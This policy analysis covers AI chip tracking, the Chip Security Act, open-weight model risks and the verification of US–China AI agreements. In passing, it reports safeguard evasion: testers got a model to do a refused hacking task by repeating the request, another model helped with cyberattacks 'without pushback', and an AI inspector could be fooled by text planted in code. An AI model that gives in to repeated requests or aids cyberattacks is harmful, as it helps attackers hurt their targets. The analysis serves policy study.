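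On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs at the time, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that the company had not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

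The requirement doesn't cover universities, resellers or companies that buy chips for their own use. It also works best with honest customers, since a shell company that plans to send its chips to China has no reason to keep the software running. Nvidia could still treat missing reports as a reason to visit the customer or refuse its next order.

According to Nvidia's technical introduction, a program on the customer's server collects signed evidence from each GPU, and Nvidia compares that evidence with the values it expects. This confirms that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The service offers this check only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but can't verify them this way. The demonstration on H100s suggests that Nvidia could add the check for Hopper chips.

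### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company's policy into a condition of export. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that it had been included by November. The White House had not endorsed it, though members of the House committee presented it as carrying out part of President Trump's AI plan.

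The bill was still not law on 3 December 2026, when Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was considering it along with other controls. Scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that American authorities are investigating for alleged smuggling, had increased support in both parties. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

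Lawmakers were circulating revised wording in November, so the details could change. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let exporters choose among periodic audits at the buyer's site, certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips, timed signals from a trusted landmark, and any other method the Commerce Department approved. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published the following month also covered chips moving from one foreign country to another or changing hands within one. That would address the gap in the Gigabyte case, where only the first sale was on record. Exporters would also have to tell the government about credible signs of diversion.

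Letting exporters choose a method makes the bill easier to comply with, but an exporter that chose occasional audits would leave the same long gaps between checks as today's inspections do. None of the methods would reveal much about chips already abroad unless their owners moved them or installed the software.

Industry has disagreed about whether the requirements are practical. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, later said that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could comply. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Fleet Intelligence suggests that Foster is right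 about the basic technology, but it has not yet been shown to work when customers try to deceive it.

### Chips that need permission to run

Under the Chip Security Act, officials could learn that a chip was in the wrong country but could not stop it from working. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a license to operate and to check it before going online.

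Periodic authorization is a version of this idea in which the permission expires. If a permit lasted 90 days, a smuggled chip would work for at most 90 days after its last renewal. A shorter permit would leave the smuggler less time, but a fault in the permit system would also shut down honest data centers sooner. Some of the technology exists, since Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by license after buying them. Periodic authorization of AI chips is still only a proposal.

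Designers could also limit how many chips work together. A chip might exchange data at full speed only with the other 71 in its rack. The owner could still use the rack to answer customers' questions, but would struggle to combine it with hundreds of others for a large training run. No AI chip on sale is known to enforce such a limit. Nvidia sold a cruder version, the H800, which had slower links than the H100 to comply with American rules. DeepSeek still trained V3 on H800s, so slower links without a cap on the number of chips were not much of an obstacle.

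All these measures are only as reliable as the chip's resistance to tampering. Bank cards and payment terminals contain hardware that protects or erases its secrets if somebody opens it, but GPU smugglers have more time and money to defeat such protections than most card thieves. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, which would take much more research to develop. It supports software checks in the meantime because a smuggler supplying a large data center would have to falsify the location of many thousands of chips.

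In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, because an owner might be able to extract a chip's secret key. Their prototype recognized the same chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. It has not been tested on a large fleet or on chips that have aged for several years.

### Privacy, security, cost and foreign trust

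Foreign companies may not want an American supplier to know where their equipment is. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group linked to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, replies that companies would do the reporting rather than the government, and that operators of data centers without an internet connection could use on-site audits. A rough location is also not very sensitive when the building is visible from space. A law could require only location and identity. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how busy each GPU is, from which an outsider could learn something about a company's work. Nvidia has published the code that gathers the data, so customers can see what leaves their servers, but they still have to trust Nvidia with it afterward.

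Nvidia has also objected on security grounds, saying it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its chips. The CAIS Action Fund responds in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text rules out reading it as a requirement for kill switches or for geofencing, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. That addresses the concern about deliberate backdoors, but accidental weaknesses remain a risk. Lava found its B300s because operators had left a different Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet, and it also discovered a serious flaw that let attackers crash the tool. Nvidia fixed that flaw, but every program that reports on a chip is another potential target for attackers.

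Cost is the weakest objection. Nvidia provides Fleet Intelligence free to data-center operators, and CSET found, according to Infobae, that timed signals would be the cheapest of the methods in the bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* says the bill could bring Nvidia new compliance costs. Nvidia could lose far more in sales if customers chose untracked chips from another country.

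How likely that is depends on whether foreign buyers trust the system. In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) argued that the bill was not yet workable and risked doing more harm than good, just as Washington was making AI deals with other governments. China's reaction supports his concern. Schneier (2025) records in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, could be tracked and shut down remotely. The regulator attributed the claims to unnamed American experts.

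Other governments may welcome some tracking. After reports of smuggling through his country, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to be more open about who was buying its chips there. Countries that want to keep receiving advanced chips have reason to show they aren't a smuggling route to China, especially since Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

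Such governments would find a permit system much harder to accept than a location check. If a country's data centers needed permit renewals from an American server to keep running, Washington could disable that country's AI industry without a cyberattack or missile strike. China would be very unlikely to agree to that for any chips it depended on. Even a friendly government might hesitate to accept location checks under the present bill if it expected Congress to add a permit requirement a year later.

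## Would chip tracking keep dangerous AI from rogue actors?

Chip tracking might not keep dangerous AI from terrorists, even if governments knew where nearly every AI chip was, because terrorists might need only a few chips, or none of their own. Threats of sabotage would hardly deter such groups. How much chip tracking would help depends on how they would obtain a dangerous system.

### Four ways to get a dangerous system

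A group could train a model itself, or steal the weights of somebody else's model and run them. It could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, or pay for access to a model running on somebody else's chips, as ordinary customers do.

| Route | Chips the group must control | What chip tracking can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train a model | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Make a large purchase or diversion hard to hide |
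| Run stolen weights | One to a few servers | Little, unless the group wants to run many copies |
| Run published weights | One to a few servers, or none if it rents them | Little, for the same reason |
| Rent access to a model | None | Nothing, since every chip is where it should be |

Chip tracking is better suited to stopping a state like North Korea than a terrorist cell. A small hostile state has power stations, front companies and engineers, so it might well try to train a model, and it would need enough chips for the purchase to show up in a chip register. A terrorist cell would have little reason to train a model when it could use a finished one. Tracking can also limit the scale of an attack, because hacking thousands of companies at once takes many copies of a model, and running them takes many chips. It would do less to stop someone from asking about a pathogen, which takes only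 one copy.

### How many chips would training take?

Suppose a training run needs 10²⁶ operations, about a fifth of what Grok 4 took, and each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so:

Number of chips = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000

A rogue group would struggle to buy, house and power that many chips unnoticed. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the same result takes about 1,200 chips three years later; at sixfold a year, it takes about 150, roughly enough to fill two of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks.

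Estimates of the real rate vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5-fold from the length of the tasks that models can complete, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but calls its method "quite unreliable". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper, gives the range in the literature as threefold to sixtyfold.

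| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Chips needed after three years |
| --- | --- |
| 3-fold | about 1,200 |
| 3.5-fold | about 750 |
| 6-fold | about 150 |
| 10-fold | about 32 |
| 60-fold | less than one |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The last row is a good reason not to extend a high estimate over several years.

The calculation may also overstate what a small group would gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones, so a group with 150 chips would not get the full benefit of either. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods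 suited to large runs because they were making their runs larger. Researchers short of chips might find methods suited to small runs.

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which scores about the same on Epoch AI's index of overall capability as Grok 4 had less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. At the speed assumed above, that would take about 1,900 chips running for 90 days. Comparing these two models exaggerates the usual rate of progress, because GPT-5 scored higher than either with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. Epoch AI also regards its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative. Still, 1,900 chips is less than 2% of the median estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024.

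Chip tracking can therefore delay rogue actors who want to train a model, but it must cover ever smaller purchases to keep working. If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, officials who investigate only orders above 10,000 chips would notice the run in the example today but miss an equivalent run two years later.

### Models that anyone can download

A group that uses an open-weight model doesn't have to train its own. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than its earlier estimate of three. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag for individual releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175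 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. The true lag could be longer, because companies may have had better models that they hadn't released.

The lag also seems longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model. The gap may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as their developers lose access to rented chips and American companies make their own models harder to copy.

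Even a finished model needs hardware to run on. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. The compressed weights alone would fill the memory of 18 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each. One server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s, at 288 gigabytes each, could hold the model with room to spare. A home computer could not, but a small company could afford such a server. A group could also settle for a weaker model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues in favor of open models, found that the best one that could run on a single server was ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best one for a single GPU was 23 points below.

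Running these models is also cheap. AISI had models attempt a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). At the developers' advertised prices, an attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Neither model finished the attack, and the simulated network had no defenders. But GLM-5.2 got about as far as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier.

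In the threefold example, the number of chips needed for training takes three years to fall to 1,200. But an open-weight release could put the same ability on one server within months of its first appearance in a closed model. Software companies can use the closed models during those months to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have equivalent tools, but chip tracking would do little to extend that period.

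### Guarding the weights and checking the users

The most useful controls on finished models therefore come before anyone downloads or steals the weights. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Developers can't withdraw downloaded copies or monitor their use, and users can often remove the training that makes a model refuse requests. When V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI found that it could get the model to comply without removing that training, by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 would help with cyberattacks "without pushback".

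If the weights stay private, the developer can decide who uses the model and watch for misuse, but this doesn't guarantee that rogue actors will be kept out either. According to *A week of new models* (2026), Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to roughly forty vetted partners in April 2026, but a small private group gained access on the day of the announcement, reportedly with a contractor's credentials. A company that discovers such an intrusion can at least close the account.

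Customers can also use a rented model to make their own through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model on them. This can take much less compute than training from scratch. A White House memo in April 2026 accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A register of chips would not reveal who was collecting the answers, so the company selling access would have to detect it.

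### Three imperfect layers

Hendrycks and colleagues intend chip tracking to work alongside other defenses. They propose three layers: compute security; information security, which protects model weights and research secrets; and AI security, which makes models hard to misuse. They don't expect any layer to be perfect.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose information security meant to stop terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of conviction, but not a superpower's spies. Companies would give access to a model's weights only to staff who need it and vet those staff more thoroughly than the law now allows, while intelligence agencies would warn the companies about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues think publicly releasing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction might be far worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely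 than a superpower to use biological weapons. They therefore want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

AI security would combine training models to refuse dangerous requests with filters on what users ask and what models answer. Companies would also check who their customers are, so that a verified virologist could get help with a pathogen that an anonymous user could not. Anyone who kept trying to evade the safeguards would lose access. Governments would test the safeguards, and a developer whose model helped someone cause a catastrophe would be presumed partly responsible.

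The plan's layers of defense mostly guard different routes, so an attacker doesn't have to get through all of them. If an attacker did, several weak layers could make a strong defense. Three independent layers that each stopped 80% of attempts would together let through fewer than 1% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%). But somebody who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to steal anything or prove their identity, and may need only one server. The proposed agreement on virology is the only part of the plan that would reliably stop that person.

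Such an agreement would require the companies that publish the best open models, many of them Chinese, to hold back their most dangerous work. Moonshot has done a little of this voluntarily. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, and the model's score on the company's own hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. That is still a high score, and no outside body set the limit. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it. Open-weight models also have benefits. For example, a hospital can run one without sending patients' data to another company. A ban limited to a few capabilities would preserve most of these benefits, though governments would have to agree on how to test for those capabilities.

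### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the main goal of compute security as treating advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". The comparison fits chip production best, because so few plants make advanced chips. Barnett thinks governments could track new chips considerably more easily than those already sold.

AI chips and highly enriched uranium are much less alike after a sale. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an unknown buyer immediately raises suspicion. Manufacturers produce AI chips in the millions, and most do ordinary commercial or scientific work, so a buyer of 150 could easily be a university or a start-up.

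The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also changes little. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one. If bomb designs improved as quickly as AI methods do in the threefold example, less than 1 kg would be enough after three years, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller thefts.

To support the comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is a good reason to think the leading companies will keep needing more chips, but it does not show how many chips a group would need to reproduce an older model, which may be dangerous enough.

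Chips become obsolete within several years, whereas uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions of years. Obsolescence helps because new chips can have better security features and smuggled ones gradually lose their value to companies at the frontier. But a terrorist group doesn't have to keep up with the frontier. Better software lets an old H100 do more than it could when it was new, and companies that replace their hardware sell the old chips cheaply. So officials would need to keep tracking chips after the leading developers no longer wanted them.

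### Nunn–Lugar and the shared interest in tracking

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Nunn–Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction program as a precedent for rivals tracking chips in their shared interest. Congress created the program in 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and its nuclear and chemical weapons were at risk of theft. American money and equipment helped the successor states guard, move and destroy the weapons. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all the nuclear warheads on their territory to Russia.

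The program is good evidence that a country will sometimes pay to secure a former enemy's most sensitive material, but the conditions were unusually favorable. Russia needed the money, the danger of theft was obvious, and better locks did not weaken the weapons Russia kept. The United States was also not trying to cut off Russia's uranium supply. Russia let the main agreement lapse in 2013, when it was richer and its relations with Washington had worsened.

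China is not short of money, and no wave of chip thefts has given it a reason to seek foreign help. But it has its own reasons to know who holds AI chips on its territory, since criminals or extremists could use them against it. Beijing could keep a register without showing it to anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues have something close to this in mind when they say the United States wants Russia to track its own fissile material. The case for a shared interest is strongest when each country keeps its own register.

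### Would China cooperate?

A joint register would be much harder to agree on, because it would also help the United States enforce its export controls against China. In the smuggling example in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a facility in Singapore diverts chips to China rather than to terrorists. If China reported every chip on its territory, the list would include many that Washington considers smuggled. Under MAIM, a list of the largest collections of chips would also show American planners which buildings to sabotage.

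American policy in late 2026 gave China more reason for suspicion. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries to Chinese customers, Tom's Hardware reports, and the developer Zhipu AI allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to these chips. Since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, slowing them down may also delay the release of models that terrorists could download. This may be chip controls' largest effect on terrorists, but it comes from restricting a great power. Beijing would be unlikely to help enforce a policy that kept AI from terrorists by holding back China's own industry.

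The controls also encourage Chinese companies to use chips that the United States can't track. *A week of new models* reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on chips from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia can add location checks to its chips, but only China can require them for chips it designs and makes. As more Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, any worldwide tracking system will depend more on Beijing's help.

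The United States and China could start with a much narrower arrangement. If 500 chips vanished from a warehouse in Shenzhen, for example, China could send the United States their serial numbers, and the United States could promise not to use the information to enforce its export controls. China might doubt that promise while American prosecutors were pursuing people who had smuggled chips to Chinese buyers. But both countries would want to recover the chips before a terrorist group got them, and neither would have to reveal what was in its own data centers.

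## Could inspection replace spying and threats?

If Washington and Beijing promised to report stolen chips, each would still have to guess how the other uses the chips it keeps. If they went further and banned automated AI research, or training runs above a set amount of compute, each would want verification, meaning agreed ways of checking that the other was complying. They would have to establish where the large clusters are, that none are undeclared, and that the declared ones are not used for forbidden work.

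Satellites can locate most of the largest campuses, but checking what they are computing requires access to the site or its staff. Ruling out a hidden cluster is even harder, because inspectors have to show that there isn't one anywhere in the country.

### Flights, AI inspectors and shared off-switches

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest mutual observation modeled on the Open Skies Treaty. Each flight took place on 72 hours' notice, with officials from the host country on board. The cameras had a resolution of about 30 cm, and any member could get copies of the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights.

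Flights over data centers are the most mature of the proposed cooperative measures, since the aircraft, cameras and rules have all worked under the Open Skies Treaty. However, China never joined the treaty, and commercial satellites now take pictures about as sharp as those from the aircraft. The flights would mainly add heat measurements and a set of images that both governments accepted as genuine. They would not show what the chips were computing.

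Inspection by an AI might replace spying and threats. Suppose China wants to know whether a data center in Texas is running automated research. The two governments would agree on an AI model and the question it had to answer. Technicians would load the model onto a sealed computer at the site, where it would read the code, the records of past jobs and samples of the chips' output. It would report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and the technicians would then erase the computer's memory while both sides watched. China would get its answer without learning the company's methods.

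Nuclear inspectors have used a simpler version of this idea. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. In the late 1990s, American, Russian and international experts also worked on instruments that would examine nuclear material behind a screen and show only a pass or a fail, but no treaty has relied on one.

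Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear checks use physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against an objective standard. They find no equivalent that would detect a dangerous AI system before it did harm. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

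An AI inspector would also have to be trustworthy. Each government would suspect the other of hiding a weakness in the model, and the host could mislead the inspector with false records or text planted in the code. Parts of the idea are feasible because AI systems can already read code well, but it is a research proposal that diplomats could not put in a treaty next year.

Joint off-switches are even less mature. They would extend periodic authorization by giving more than one country control of the permits. If either country could withhold permission on its own, China could shut down American data centers during a trade dispute. But if both had to agree to a shutdown instead, an American company could continue a reckless project for as long as Washington protected it.

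No AI chip on sale is known to be secure enough for a joint off-switch, which would have to withstand years of tampering by the chips' owner, possibly with a government's help. Cryptographers do know how to split a key among several holders, and Britain and the United States had a two-key system for the Thor nuclear missiles based in England from 1958 to 1963. But the two countries were allies, and soldiers guarded the missiles.

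### What a random inspection can find

Random sampling can expose forbidden work as well as missing chips. Suppose 2% of the racks at a large declared site are breaking the rules, and an inspector checks 100 racks at random:

Chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

| Share of racks breaking the rules | Chance of detection, 100 checked | Chance of detection, 300 checked |
| --- | --- | --- |
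| 5% | 99% | almost certain |
| 2% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% |

Sampling works well for detecting a large training run, which needs many racks, but poorly for detecting copies of a dangerous model running on one or two racks.

The calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes every violation on sight. If the inspector missed half of them, checking 100 racks would have a 63% chance of finding at least one, the same as if only 1% of the racks were breaking the rules and the inspector caught every violation. The calculation also assumes that nobody can stop the forbidden work when the inspector arrives. Inspectors would therefore need records of what each rack did over the past few months, in a form that the owner could not secretly alter.

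### Clusters that nobody declared

Suppose the owner of a 1,000-rack site moves the 20 racks used for cheating to an undeclared warehouse. The amount of cheating is the same, but the chance of finding it at the declared site falls from 87% to zero, even if the inspector checks every remaining rack.

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the place where it was least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch it 87% of the time at a declared site, while foreign spies would find a hidden site 30% of the time, it would build the hidden site. Checking 300 racks at the declared site instead of 100 would then make no difference, and the money for the extra checks would be better spent looking for hidden sites.

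Inspections limited to what a country declares can miss a secret program, as the International Atomic Energy Agency learned in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq pursued a secret enrichment program, partly in other buildings at a complex they visited. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared places, in countries that accept it.

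For AI, the equivalent would be to count the chips leaving the factories and subtract those at declared sites. Even a good count would leave a gap. If officials could not account for 3% of a national stock of a million chips, 30,000 would be missing, nearly enough for the 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example. Officials would need other ways to investigate the gap, such as short-notice inspections of any suspicious building and protection for employees who report a secret site.

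### Checking the work without seeing the secrets

Inspectors could check a training run by repeating some of its steps. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short mathematical fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the weights. Inspectors would later take fingerprints from a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the fingerprints matched the developer's record. Repeating 1% of a run would take about 1% of its compute.

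The method has gaps. Two honest runs of the same step can give slightly different results because chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Repeating a step requires the developer's data and code, so it has to happen somewhere neither side can secretly copy them. A dishonest developer might also hide what the chips had been doing by inventing a plausible record of a run that never took place.

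*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to verify such agreements. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three, such as whistleblower programs, depend on people. A cheating government would have to defeat all six. But many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been through hostile testing, and the report lists substantial research problems to solve first.

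The separate devices are attractive because neither country would have to trust the other's chips. Training requires far more traffic between racks than answering customers' questions does, and a sealed device on the cables could measure that traffic without reading it. This partly answers Fujimoto and Benz, because traffic is a physical quantity that both sides could measure. But traffic shows only what kind of work a data center is doing, not how dangerous the resulting model is. Measuring it would also have limited use against an intelligence recursion, which mixes inference with small experiments.

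*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from MIRI, is more optimistic about what is possible now. It accepts that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argues that more access can often substitute for them. An inspector who can walk through the building, read the records and question the engineers can work with less sophisticated equipment. On this view, governments could start soon if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in and risk exposing secrets to them.

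### Three inspections or seven

Governments have failed before to agree on how much inspection to allow. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins with the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and they never reached a complete ban. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required such intrusive checks.

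Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections a year would have had a 6% chance of catching a single secret test, and seven would have had a 14% chance. If a country ran one secret test a year for five years, the chances of catching at least one would rise to 27% and 53%. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

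Inspections that were poor at detecting a single test could still have been fairly good at exposing a long program. With AI, inspectors may not get a second chance, because one successful recursion could be all a violator needs.

The United States and the Soviet Union later tried a limit that was easier to measure. In 1974 they agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect until 1990 because the United States doubted that compliance could be verified. Two years earlier, scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site. A limit on training compute would also be easier to measure, but it would lead to similar arguments about measurement.

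To show where those arguments would lead, Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a certain size. Cloud companies and laboratories would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run office would compare these with lists of chips and ask to visit if they did not match. The agreement would only give each country warning, without stopping either from developing AI, so both would concede less than if they accepted a limit on what they can build.

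Even this modest arrangement would create a conflict between assurance and secrecy. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance also exposes weaknesses. He adds that in AI, such problems can make one another worse. If inspectors get better software for analyzing a site's power records, they can detect more violations, but they can also infer more about how the company trains its models. The company then wants to hand over less, and politicians who dislike the agreement use the resulting uncertainty to demand more access. Better technology could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

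A pass-or-fail inspector is meant to avoid this conflict. It might work for one narrow question, as the neutron detector did. But a government that doubted a "compliant" result would have nothing to examine and would probably ask for the underlying data.

Daley also writes, "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." Both countries benefit from declaring training runs if neither expects a small lead to last. But if a large enough lead could bring permanent dominance, the country in front has no reason to warn its rival. This is awkward for MAIM, because its central premise is that such a lead may be possible.

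### Can threats win inspections?

The argument for MAIM is that the threat of sabotage makes secrecy less valuable to the leading country and inspection more attractive. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis calls this step circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to attack over activity it can't yet see.

To get around this, he suggests threatening other assets, such as ordinary data centers, but he says this appears to be unprecedented and needs more research. He adds that any transparency gained this way would need very close scrutiny, since a government forced to allow inspections would have a strong incentive to show inspectors a harmless site and do the real work elsewhere.

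Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can begin with espionage and "mature into a system of international verification". They argue that governments won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and that maintaining deterrence gives them one. They also think a rival's refusal to allow inspections would confirm its hostile intentions.

The value of a refusal as evidence depends on how often governments with nothing to hide would also refuse. Suppose spies estimate a 30% chance that a site hosts a dangerous project, and a government hiding one would refuse an inspection 80% of the time.

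| An innocent government would refuse | Chance that a government which refuses is guilty |
| --- | --- |
| 20% of the time | 63% |
| 70% of the time | 33% |

If an inspection would do them little harm, innocent governments usually accept it, so a refusal doubles the suspicion. This breaks the circle, because weak intelligence is enough to justify the request, and the response provides evidence that the spies could not. But if an inspection would expose valuable secrets, innocent governments refuse nearly as often as guilty ones, and the suspicion hardly changes. For a refusal to be strong evidence, Hendrycks and Khoja therefore need inspections that reveal very little, and those depend on the least mature technology.

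The history of nuclear arms control partly fits their account. In 1972 Washington and Moscow relied on their own satellites and other national means to check the first agreements limiting strategic weapons, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. They did not accept extensive inspections on each other's territory until a 1987 treaty. Rivals can therefore move from spying to inspection, but Washington and Moscow took 15 years to do it, while MAIM's defenders hope the standoff will have to last only "some years". Progress can also reverse, as it did when New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026, an expiry Fujimoto and Benz note.

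Iraq is a less encouraging case. In late 2002, under the threat of an American invasion, it let United Nations weapons inspectors return. They found no evidence of a revived nuclear program, but the United States did not accept their findings and invaded in March 2003. An AI agreement obtained by threats would carry the same risk, so the parties would need to agree in advance on what evidence would satisfy them.

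### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but not inspection. They held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly matching accounts of next steps that the two governments published on 25 and 26 September. The governments planned to "exchange views on risks and benefits" again in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The main difference was that the White House used the name Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions chips, data centers or inspections.

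The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Common testing methods could eventually help governments define a dangerous capability, but neither government could use them to check whether a company in the other country had tested all its models.

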